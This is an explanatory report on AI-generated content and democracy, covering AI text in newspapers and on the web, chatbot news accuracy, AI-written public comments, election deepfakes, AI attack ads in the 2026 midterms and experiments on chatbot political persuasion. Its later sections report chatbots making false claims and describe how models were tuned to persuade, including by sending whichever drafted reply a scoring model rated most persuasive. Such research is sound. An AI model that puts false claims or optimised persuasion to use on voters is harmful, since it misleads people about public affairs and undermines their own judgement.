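# AI-generated content and democracy: elections, persuasion, public information and content labelling

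## What did the White House ask in 2023, and what is known about news, schools and public comment?

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has made or substantially altered. It became cheap and common after late 2022, when the public gained access to chatbots that run on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write and converse. Tools that turn a written description into a picture or a voice recording spread at about the same time. Researchers and governments connect this content with democracy because voters, officials and journalists need to know who is speaking and whether a recording is genuine. Their concerns include fake recordings of candidates, automated political persuasion, unreliable news and large numbers of machine-written letters to government.

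In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science, asked the public for help preparing a National AI Strategy. Its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains 29 questions, on subjects from national security and civil rights to jobs and public services. Responses were due by 7 July 2023. In Question 15, OSTP asked what key challenges AI systems pose to democracy and how the United States should deal with the effects of AI-generated content, particularly on the information ecosystem (all the channels through which people learn about public affairs), education, the electoral process and participatory policymaking (the ways the public takes part in making policy).

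Much of the debate since then has been about deepfakes. A deepfake is an AI-made image, audio clip or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, such as the video in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine appears to surrender to Russia. A cheap fake misleads without AI by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real footage, such as the slowed-down recording in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seems to slur her words. Cheap fakes are very common but easy to forget. In its reply to the White House, *US Office of Science and Technology Policy Request For Information* (2023), the human rights organisation WITNESS described its rapid-response service for fact-checkers who suspect a deepfake. Many of the cases they brought turned out to be crude edits or real material in a false context.

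Several respondents took up question 15 or its subject. Shahi and Conner (2023), writing for the Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, focused on elections. They wanted state and local election officials to have better detection tools, and federal certification for any AI system that helps to run a federal election. Accountable Tech (2023), an advocacy group, asked the government to enforce existing election law, to rule that deliberately deceptive AI campaign advertisements are illegal, and to press companies to watermark AI-made media with a signal that a matching detector can find. *White House OSTP Comments on AI* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, also favoured labels, partly because Americans disagree about which information is false, and a label that only records whether AI made something might avoid that dispute. *Response to the White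 House OSTP Request for Information* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, argues for applying the administration's existing Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights across federal agencies and for steering AI development towards public goals, but does not address the question directly.

Shahi and Conner urged OSTP to deliver the strategy by the end of 2023, but OSTP seems never to have published it. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, in October 2023. By 2025, under a new president, OSTP was collecting comments for a different document, an AI Action Plan. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) at Harvard was among the commenters.

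### AI-written news and web pages

People worry about the information ecosystem mainly because generative AI removes most of the work of making false content. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that social media had already made it almost free to spread a false story, but someone still had to write the story or doctor the picture.

How much AI text people publish is hard to measure because hardly anyone labels it. Researchers rely on detectors, programs that estimate from a text's style whether a language model wrote it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published on their websites between June and September 2025. Pangram classed about 5% as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

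Newspapers varied widely around that average of roughly 9%. Those with a circulation above 100,000 had AI text in 1.7% of their articles, and smaller ones in 9.3%. The rate was 8% in English and 31% in other languages, mostly Spanish. Rates were high for weather, science and health coverage and low for reports on war and crime. The pattern by topic is mildly reassuring, because a weather report from a template is unlikely to mislead a voter. The higher rate at smaller papers is less reassuring, because a small local paper may be the only one that covers its town council. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. Some of the flagged opinion pieces were by senators and governors.

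News outlets rarely told readers when they used AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged as AI-generated by hand and found a disclosure in seven, and 186 of the 200 outlets in their sample had no public policy on AI. Outlets may have kept quiet to avoid losing readers' trust. The team cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew that an AI wrote it. That reaction has some basis, since the team found hallucinations (claims that a language model has made up) in 41% of the articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated, about eight times the rate in human-written news.

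These findings all depend on a single detector, Pangram, whose makers are among the paper's co-authors. False positives are probably not the main problem. An outside evaluation put Pangram's false positive rate at 0.08%, which would mean about 150 wrong flags in a collection of this size, out of some 17,000 flags in total. The "mixed" label is harder to interpret, because Pangram cannot show whether AI drafted a passage, translated it or edited it. A rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same result as Pangram for 98% of the articles Pangram labelled human but only 78% of those it flagged.

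For the web as a whole, the best estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, and they corrected for the mistakes of their detectors. The idea behind such a correction is simple. Suppose a share *p* of pages contains AI text, and a detector catches a fraction *s* of those pages but also wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others. The share of pages it flags is then *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and it follows that

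*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

As an invented example, if a detector catches 90% of AI pages, wrongly flags 5% of human pages and flags 20% of all pages, the true share of AI pages is about 18%. The team estimated the false-flag rate, *f*, from pages published before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text, and the catch rate, *s*, from collections of texts of known origin. Their full model lets both rates differ between kinds of page and carries the uncertainty through to the result.

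Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Most of the growth was on pages that few people visit. The team sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. On the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, 27.5% of pages had AI text, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites. AI text was also less common on government and university pages than on commercial ones.

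These are counts of pages, so a page that nobody opens counts as much as a front page. A hair salon that had a chatbot polish its opening paragraph adds to the total just as a fake news site does. The 24% therefore shows how normal AI writing has become, but it is little evidence of how much falsehood people read. It also doesn't measure what is being written now. Visokay and colleagues mention work by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of *newly published* English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Both findings can be true, because the share among all pages will keep rising towards the share among new ones. However, a level share among new articles does not by itself explain why the rise got steeper.

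### Chatbots as a source of news

AI also reaches news readers more directly when they ask a chatbot for the news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The institute's figure a year earlier was 7%.

The largest test of AI assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, which here means adding a slant that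 the source did not contain.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that was widely reported. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Some answers cited a page that did not support the claim, for example, or gave no source at all. Serious inaccuracy affected 20% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and the other three assistants in 15% to 24%, so Gemini alone accounts for more than half of the sourcing failures. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio sketch as reporting. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and best on settled facts such as the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

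The raters worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, and the EBU used the results to call for more control by publishers over their material. Nobody rated human-written summaries for comparison. The broadcasters also began each question by telling the assistant to use their own material where possible, which may have led to some of the strained sourcing. Still, one in five answers had a serious factual problem, which is a poor record, and the raters' interests seem unlikely to explain all of it. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

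Other testers have asked a narrower question, whether chatbots repeat specific false stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining answers all corrected the claim, correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%.

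Results were better a year later, at least for foreign propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard researchers, who wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google objected that the questions were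 rare.

The EBU's 45% and NPR's 7% measure different things, so they do not show a fall in errors. The EBU's journalists counted any serious flaw in an answer to an ordinary news question, whereas NPR counted only answers that let a known falsehood stand. NPR's comparison with search is also loose, because a page of links failed only if all the relevant ones were false. Still, NPR's test shows that by mid-2026 a person who typed in a question with a false premise was usually better off with a chatbot than with a search page. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got a compatible result with more routine questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they did present outdated rules as current, and they gave rules for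 one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere, which could mislead someone trying to find out about voter ID.

Chatbots also depend on the journalism they may be displacing. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who tested models on false stories that had received little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose the more obvious falsehoods, so this doesn't prove that their work caused the difference. But if it did, news organisations' loss of readers is a problem for chatbots too. The EBU cites the *Financial Times* as having lost 25% to 30% of its traffic from search.

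### Letters and public comment

Legislators and government agencies learn what people think partly from the letters they receive. Writing a letter used to take some effort, so staff could take it as a sign that the writer cared. They could also recognise an organised campaign by its repeated wording. Neither sign is very reliable now, because a chatbot can write ten thousand letters that make the same demand in different words. In May 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside scientists and engineers, asked the public how to keep people's contact with their representatives from being "drowned out by AI-generated noise".

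Agencies were already vulnerable to AI-generated comments in 2019. That year Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran the best-known test on elected officials. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails on six policy issues to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the rest. The reply rates for the two groups differed by only about two percentage points. Legislators and their staff would probably have answered far fewer of GPT-3's emails if they had recognized them as machine-written.

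A reply is a weak sign of influence, though. Staff may send a standard answer to a letter they have barely read, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether anyone's vote moved. They also sent each office only a handful of letters, so they did not test what happens when an office is flooded with them. The experiment does show that letters written by a model far weaker than today's could pass as constituents' letters, and later models must have made that easier.

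AI authorship itself may not be the problem. Someone who writes poor English and uses a chatbot to object to a new rule is taking part in policymaking, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked in question 14 of its request how AI could strengthen this sort of engagement. The harm comes from letters in the names of people who do not exist or never agreed to sign. A detector of AI-generated text would flag honest writers as well as frauds. Checking that signatories are real would address this harm more directly, but would burden people who have good reason to stay anonymous. OSTP asked respondents to its own request to give a name and submit only once, and trusted them to do so. Federal agencies have one protection that legislators lack, because they are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them like votes. Ten thousand versions of one argument should therefore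 weigh no more than one, though someone still has to read them.

### Teaching people to recognise AI-generated content

PCAST also asked how to help everyone, including political and educational leaders, develop the skills to identify AI-generated misinformation and impersonation. BBC research cited by the EBU shows a need for such teaching, since it found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

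It is difficult to teach people to judge content more accurately without just making them more suspicious. Researchers separate the two by measuring discernment, the gap between how often people believe genuine items and how often they believe fake ones. For example, a class might accept 80% of real videos and 60% of fake ones before a lesson, then 60% of real videos and 40% of fake ones after it. The pupils would fall for fewer fakes, but the gap would still be 20 points. They would have learned to doubt all videos a little more, which would make it easier for a politician to persuade them that a genuine recording is a deepfake.

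John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found something close to this in two online experiments published in 2022. They warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help people pick out the manipulated videos, and it made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. This does not rule out that longer teaching, with practice and feedback, does better than a short warning. WITNESS reported a similar effect from its casework, though not from a controlled study. When members of the public ran footage through online detection tools, the results sometimes added to the doubt about real videos.

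The content of a lesson probably matters a good deal. Advice about spotting visible flaws goes out of date quickly. In 2023 NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics mentioned a Toronto mayoral candidate's advertisement that showed a constituent with three arms, a mistake image generators now seldom make. Checking what other sources say about a claim stays useful for longer, and AI may help with it. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that he often starts with a chatbot or Google's AI Mode on subjects outside his expertise, partly because they can find debunks in other languages. Abu-Fadel quotes him as saying "you would be ecstatic" if three-quarters of students got NPR's propaganda questions right with a search engine.

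## Have deepfakes and AI-made advertisements changed elections?

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and warned that AI was making it worse. Dozens of countries held elections that year, the first in which almost anyone could fake a recording of a candidate in a few minutes. Several groups kept lists of the fakes they found, and they found fewer than people had expected from the warnings.

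### The 2024 elections

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in elections worldwide that WIRED magazine kept during 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they sorted the cases by apparent intent, classing a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to make people believe something false, for instance by faking a candidate's words. They did not class as deceptive any parodies, campaign material whose makers were open about using AI, or chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions.

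They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material rather than to mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out typed messages when he met voters. Some of the non-deceptive cases could still do harm. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong voting date can make someone miss the vote.

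For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the pair estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring a voice actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video in the database showed a hired stage actor and involved no AI. Their estimates depend on how close a copy has to be to count as similar, and the database leaves out anything that journalists didn't notice. The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries, so a complete count would certainly be higher than 78, but other trackers did not list thousands of cases either.

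Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were far more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, collected more than 1,000 false claims about the 2024 US election and found that about 6% of them used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan note that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in that collection, and more than 20 times as often as deepfakes in Bangladesh. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a real speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

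Researchers who looked for an effect on election results found little. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied. The Abundance Institute's *Part V* describes about 42 weeks of monitoring that found no evidence of harm to the process or outcome of the US presidential election. Brookings, a Washington research institute that kept an archive of AI use in the campaign, saw no widespread attempt to deceive voters in the general election, but stressed that it had only a partial view.

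These projects tracked content but did not measure how people voted. They can rule out large numbers of successful deepfakes, but they could have missed a small effect in a close race. People who think deepfakes have already swung an election usually point to Slovakia in 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost, but nobody has found a way to separate the recording's effect from everything else that happened that week.

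### The Biden robocall

The best-documented American case began on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received an automated phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, arranged the calls. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that Kramer paid him $150 to make the recording, which took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. Kramer said he spent about $500 in total.

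The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls and broadcasting, fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID, because he had made the calls appear to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not recognised it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges.

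Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, and no one knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many did, since a listener would have to believe that the president was phoning in person to discourage voting. They also point out that Kramer could have hired an impersonator, because the call was a recording. AI probably saved him some time and a few hundred dollars. He reached thousands of homes through ordinary robocalling, which the regulator could punish under rules that predate voice cloning.

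### Distribution and demand

Kapoor and Narayanan generalise from cases like this one. Someone who wants to mislead voters has to make false material, then get people to see it and believe it. AI makes the material almost free to produce, but producing it was already cheap. They regard distribution as the real bottleneck, and AI does not make that cheaper.

They argue that belief in fakes depends on demand, because people look for information that fits their views and are less sceptical when they find it. A false story therefore does best among people who already agree with its message, and they will accept a crude edit or even a clip from a video game. People on the other side will probably reject the story however well made it is. If this is right, more fakes would mostly compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans and win over few new people.

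The abundance of cheap fakes fits this account well, because their makers would have had more reason to switch to AI if quality mattered much. But it is not direct evidence about persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are about equally able to reach voters. The argument also concerns content that people come across, not chatbots that argue with a voter one to one, which researchers have tested separately.

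### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because many of the people using AI now had large budgets for distribution. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of AI-made ads in May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) and an update in September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The journalists Greenwood (*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026) and Rogelberg (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026) reported the October figures.

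| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors (share of ads) | Democratic or liberal sponsors (share of ads) | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |

The project's staff found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes and other AI visuals. They took the spending on each ad from estimates by AdImpact, a company that monitors advertising. They call the tally an undercount, since an ad that uses AI for a background or a script is easy to miss. But the $137 million total includes the full cost of showing each ad, even if AI supplied only a stock image of a handshake, so it doesn't measure spending on deepfakes.

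Some of the growth probably came from better searching. In May the project's coders had only just started checking ads themselves, and the list relied more heavily on news reports and on ads that disclosed their use of AI. That would also help explain why the share without a disclaimer rose afterwards. But AI use was clearly growing too, as 20 of the 33 ads on the May list had first appeared since the start of April.

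After the election, the journalism site Nieman Lab gave a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The article took the figure from a piece by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute, and described it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. That multiple matches the Wesleyan Media Project's figure of less than $50,000 for 2024, so the comparison probably rests on that project's data. The comparison is not very informative, because the 2024 figure is so small and may be an undercount. The project described its tracking of AI ads as new in May 2026, so it may have missed more of them in 2024. Campaigns were experimenting with AI by 2024. According to the Social Science Research Council, three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves.

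Total spending on political advertising for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The AI ads that researchers identified therefore account for about 2% of the total, or less than 3% if the post-election figure is right.

The Senate race in Texas produced some of the most prominent examples. One ad from the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-made version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) examines another AI-made ad, from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, which showed Talarico wearing a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and singing about transgender children. That ad drew millions of views online.

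Republicans also used AI against each other. During the primary, Paxton shared an AI-made video showing his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). There are fewer Democratic examples. Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat who ran for mayor of New York in 2025 as an independent, released an AI-made ad in which he worked as a subway conductor and a stockbroker, according to the newsletter The Donut (2026). That ad made no false claims about an opponent, but Cuomo's campaign also posted an AI-made attack on his rival Zohran Mamdani and soon deleted it.

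Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending in the October count. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads because their leaders have championed the technology. Republican operatives gave a more practical reason in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), saying that the ads are cheaper and easier to make. Democrats often tried to benefit from the difference. Shuham (2026) reported in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that one Talarico ad carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI". The real gap in AI use may be somewhat smaller than the count suggests, because obvious deepfakes are easier to detect than discreet uses.

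None of these figures measures votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral impact was yet to be seen, and the post-election spending total does not show it either. Results of single races are poor evidence of that impact. Cuomo used AI and lost. Cornyn lost to Paxton after the dancing video, but the video was a tiny part of the campaign, and candidates and groups spent more than $164 million on the Texas Senate primaries.

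The midterms show that distributing an ad still costs far more than making one. Sponsors spent more than $600,000 on average to put each identified AI ad in front of voters, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But their estimate that a few hundred dollars would buy the same thing without AI looks less reliable. That might cover a cloned voice or a doctored photograph, but a realistic musical number starring an opponent would have needed actors and visual effects. AI seems to have let campaigns that could already reach millions of people run a kind of attack ad that few would have paid for before.

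Such ads can also work without fooling anyone. Viewers probably didn't think that Talarico really sang in that dress, with few exceptions. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor suggests that seeing a public figure do something bad may leave negative feelings even in people who know the scene is synthetic. Similarly, in experiments published in 2026 by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, many participants who watched a deepfake confession relied on it when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that the video was fake. But satirical cartoons may work in the same way, and nobody has shown that an AI ad damages a candidate more than a conventional attack would.

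### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help politicians by making it easier to dismiss genuine, embarrassing evidence as AI-made, an advantage called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for instance, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed the event. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he considers the liar's dividend a greater danger than people believing fakes.

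The main experimental evidence comes from the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician from either a written report or video. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. The denials either suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more or urged supporters to rally against opponents who spread lies. Others saw the politician apologise or say nothing.

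Both sorts of denial raised support for the politician, including among opponents, more than an apology or silence did when people had read about the scandal, but they mostly failed when people had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before the public had tools that could turn a sentence into a realistic video. People may trust video less now, which would make false denials of it more effective. The online experiments in which deepfake warnings made people doubt real political videos give some reason to expect this, but the result for video needs repeating.

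### Rules on AI in political advertising

No federal law requires political ads to disclose the use of AI. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, for a rule against deliberately deceptive AI campaign ads. In September 2024 the commission decided against making one, saying that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly stops campaigns from pretending to speak for their opponents, so it probably does not cover an attack ad that a candidate publishes openly, as Paxton did. Soon after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that robocalls with AI voices need the recipient's consent. It also proposed requiring broadcasters to announce AI content in political ads, but has not adopted the rule.

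States have moved faster, with sixteen passing laws on AI in elections around the 2024 campaign, according to PolitiFact. By October 2026, 30 states required some form of disclaimer, Greenwood reported, but only 27% of the AI ads in the October count had one. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) links the missing disclaimers to the patchwork of state laws. Many of these laws apply only to deceptive content or only near an election. A 2019 Texas law, for example, bans certain deepfake videos in the 30 days before a vote, but the *Sound of Music* ad was circulating by June.

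Campaigns also have a reason not to volunteer that they used AI. In a 2024 experiment that the researcher Scott Brennen described to Marketplace (2024), labels saying that an ad used AI slightly lowered people's opinions of the candidate behind it. Opinions fell when people judged candidates from their own party or with no party, but not when they judged candidates from the opposing party. The effect was small partly because many viewers never noticed the label. Participants gave the least support to requiring labels only on deceptive uses, the approach most states had chosen.

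Courts have been wary of laws that go beyond disclosure. In 2024 California banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote and required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge, John Mendez, suspended the ban that October, partly because the required label for parodies would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both measures, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and that the duty on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Kohls and a state legislator also challenged a similar law in Minnesota, without success. The courts there held that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that the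 legislator had waited too long, so they did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

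## How far can AI change people's political views?

Unlike an advertisement or a fake recording, which gives every viewer the same message, a chatbot can answer each voter's objections one by one, and can do this with thousands of voters at once. Researchers have tested how much this changes people's views in online experiments, most of which follow the same steps.

Participants first rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to one of two groups. The treatment group talks with a chatbot instructed to persuade people to take one side. The control group talks with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics, or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

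Researchers need the control group because people often give a slightly different answer the second time, whatever happened in between. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 51. The effect of the conversation is the treatment group's 10-point change minus the control group's 1-point change, or 9 points.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

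*Science* published the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The team collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points.

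Conversation worked better than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it about 3 points more than that. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear gain from interaction, but its studies were much smaller and could have missed a difference this large.

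Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the study's trend predicts from training models with a hundred times the computing power used for today's.

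The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching them to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive. Adding a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind worked better. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial ones. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company's restrictions on its own chatbot would therefore not stop a determined campaign from building a persuasive one itself.

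Personalisation made little difference. Many people have feared that AI would use personal data to find the right argument for each voter, as the firm Cambridge Analytica was said to have done in 2016. The team gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found that GPT-4's messages tailored to individuals worked no better than its generic ones.

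Of the eight prompts, the one that told the model to present facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than that basic prompt, including moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values. Prompts that led models to make more factual claims generally had larger effects, and each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. This doesn't prove that every added fact persuades, because a prompt also changes other things about a conversation.

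### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the claims, using an AI system with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell when the researchers prompted models to give more facts. With this information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

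The team estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models probably make more false claims when told to produce a long list of facts for one side because they run out of good ones. The result is still discouraging, because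 the errors don't hurt a campaign that only wants to win.

### Conversations about real candidates

Most of the issues in the *Science* study were policies on which many people have no firm view. Views of candidates in a national election ought to be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before elections in three countries. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs.

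In the election experiments, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other. They then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The team's main figures are the gap between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's. The team did not compare either group with a control group.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
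|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Massachusetts measure, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 points | not tested |

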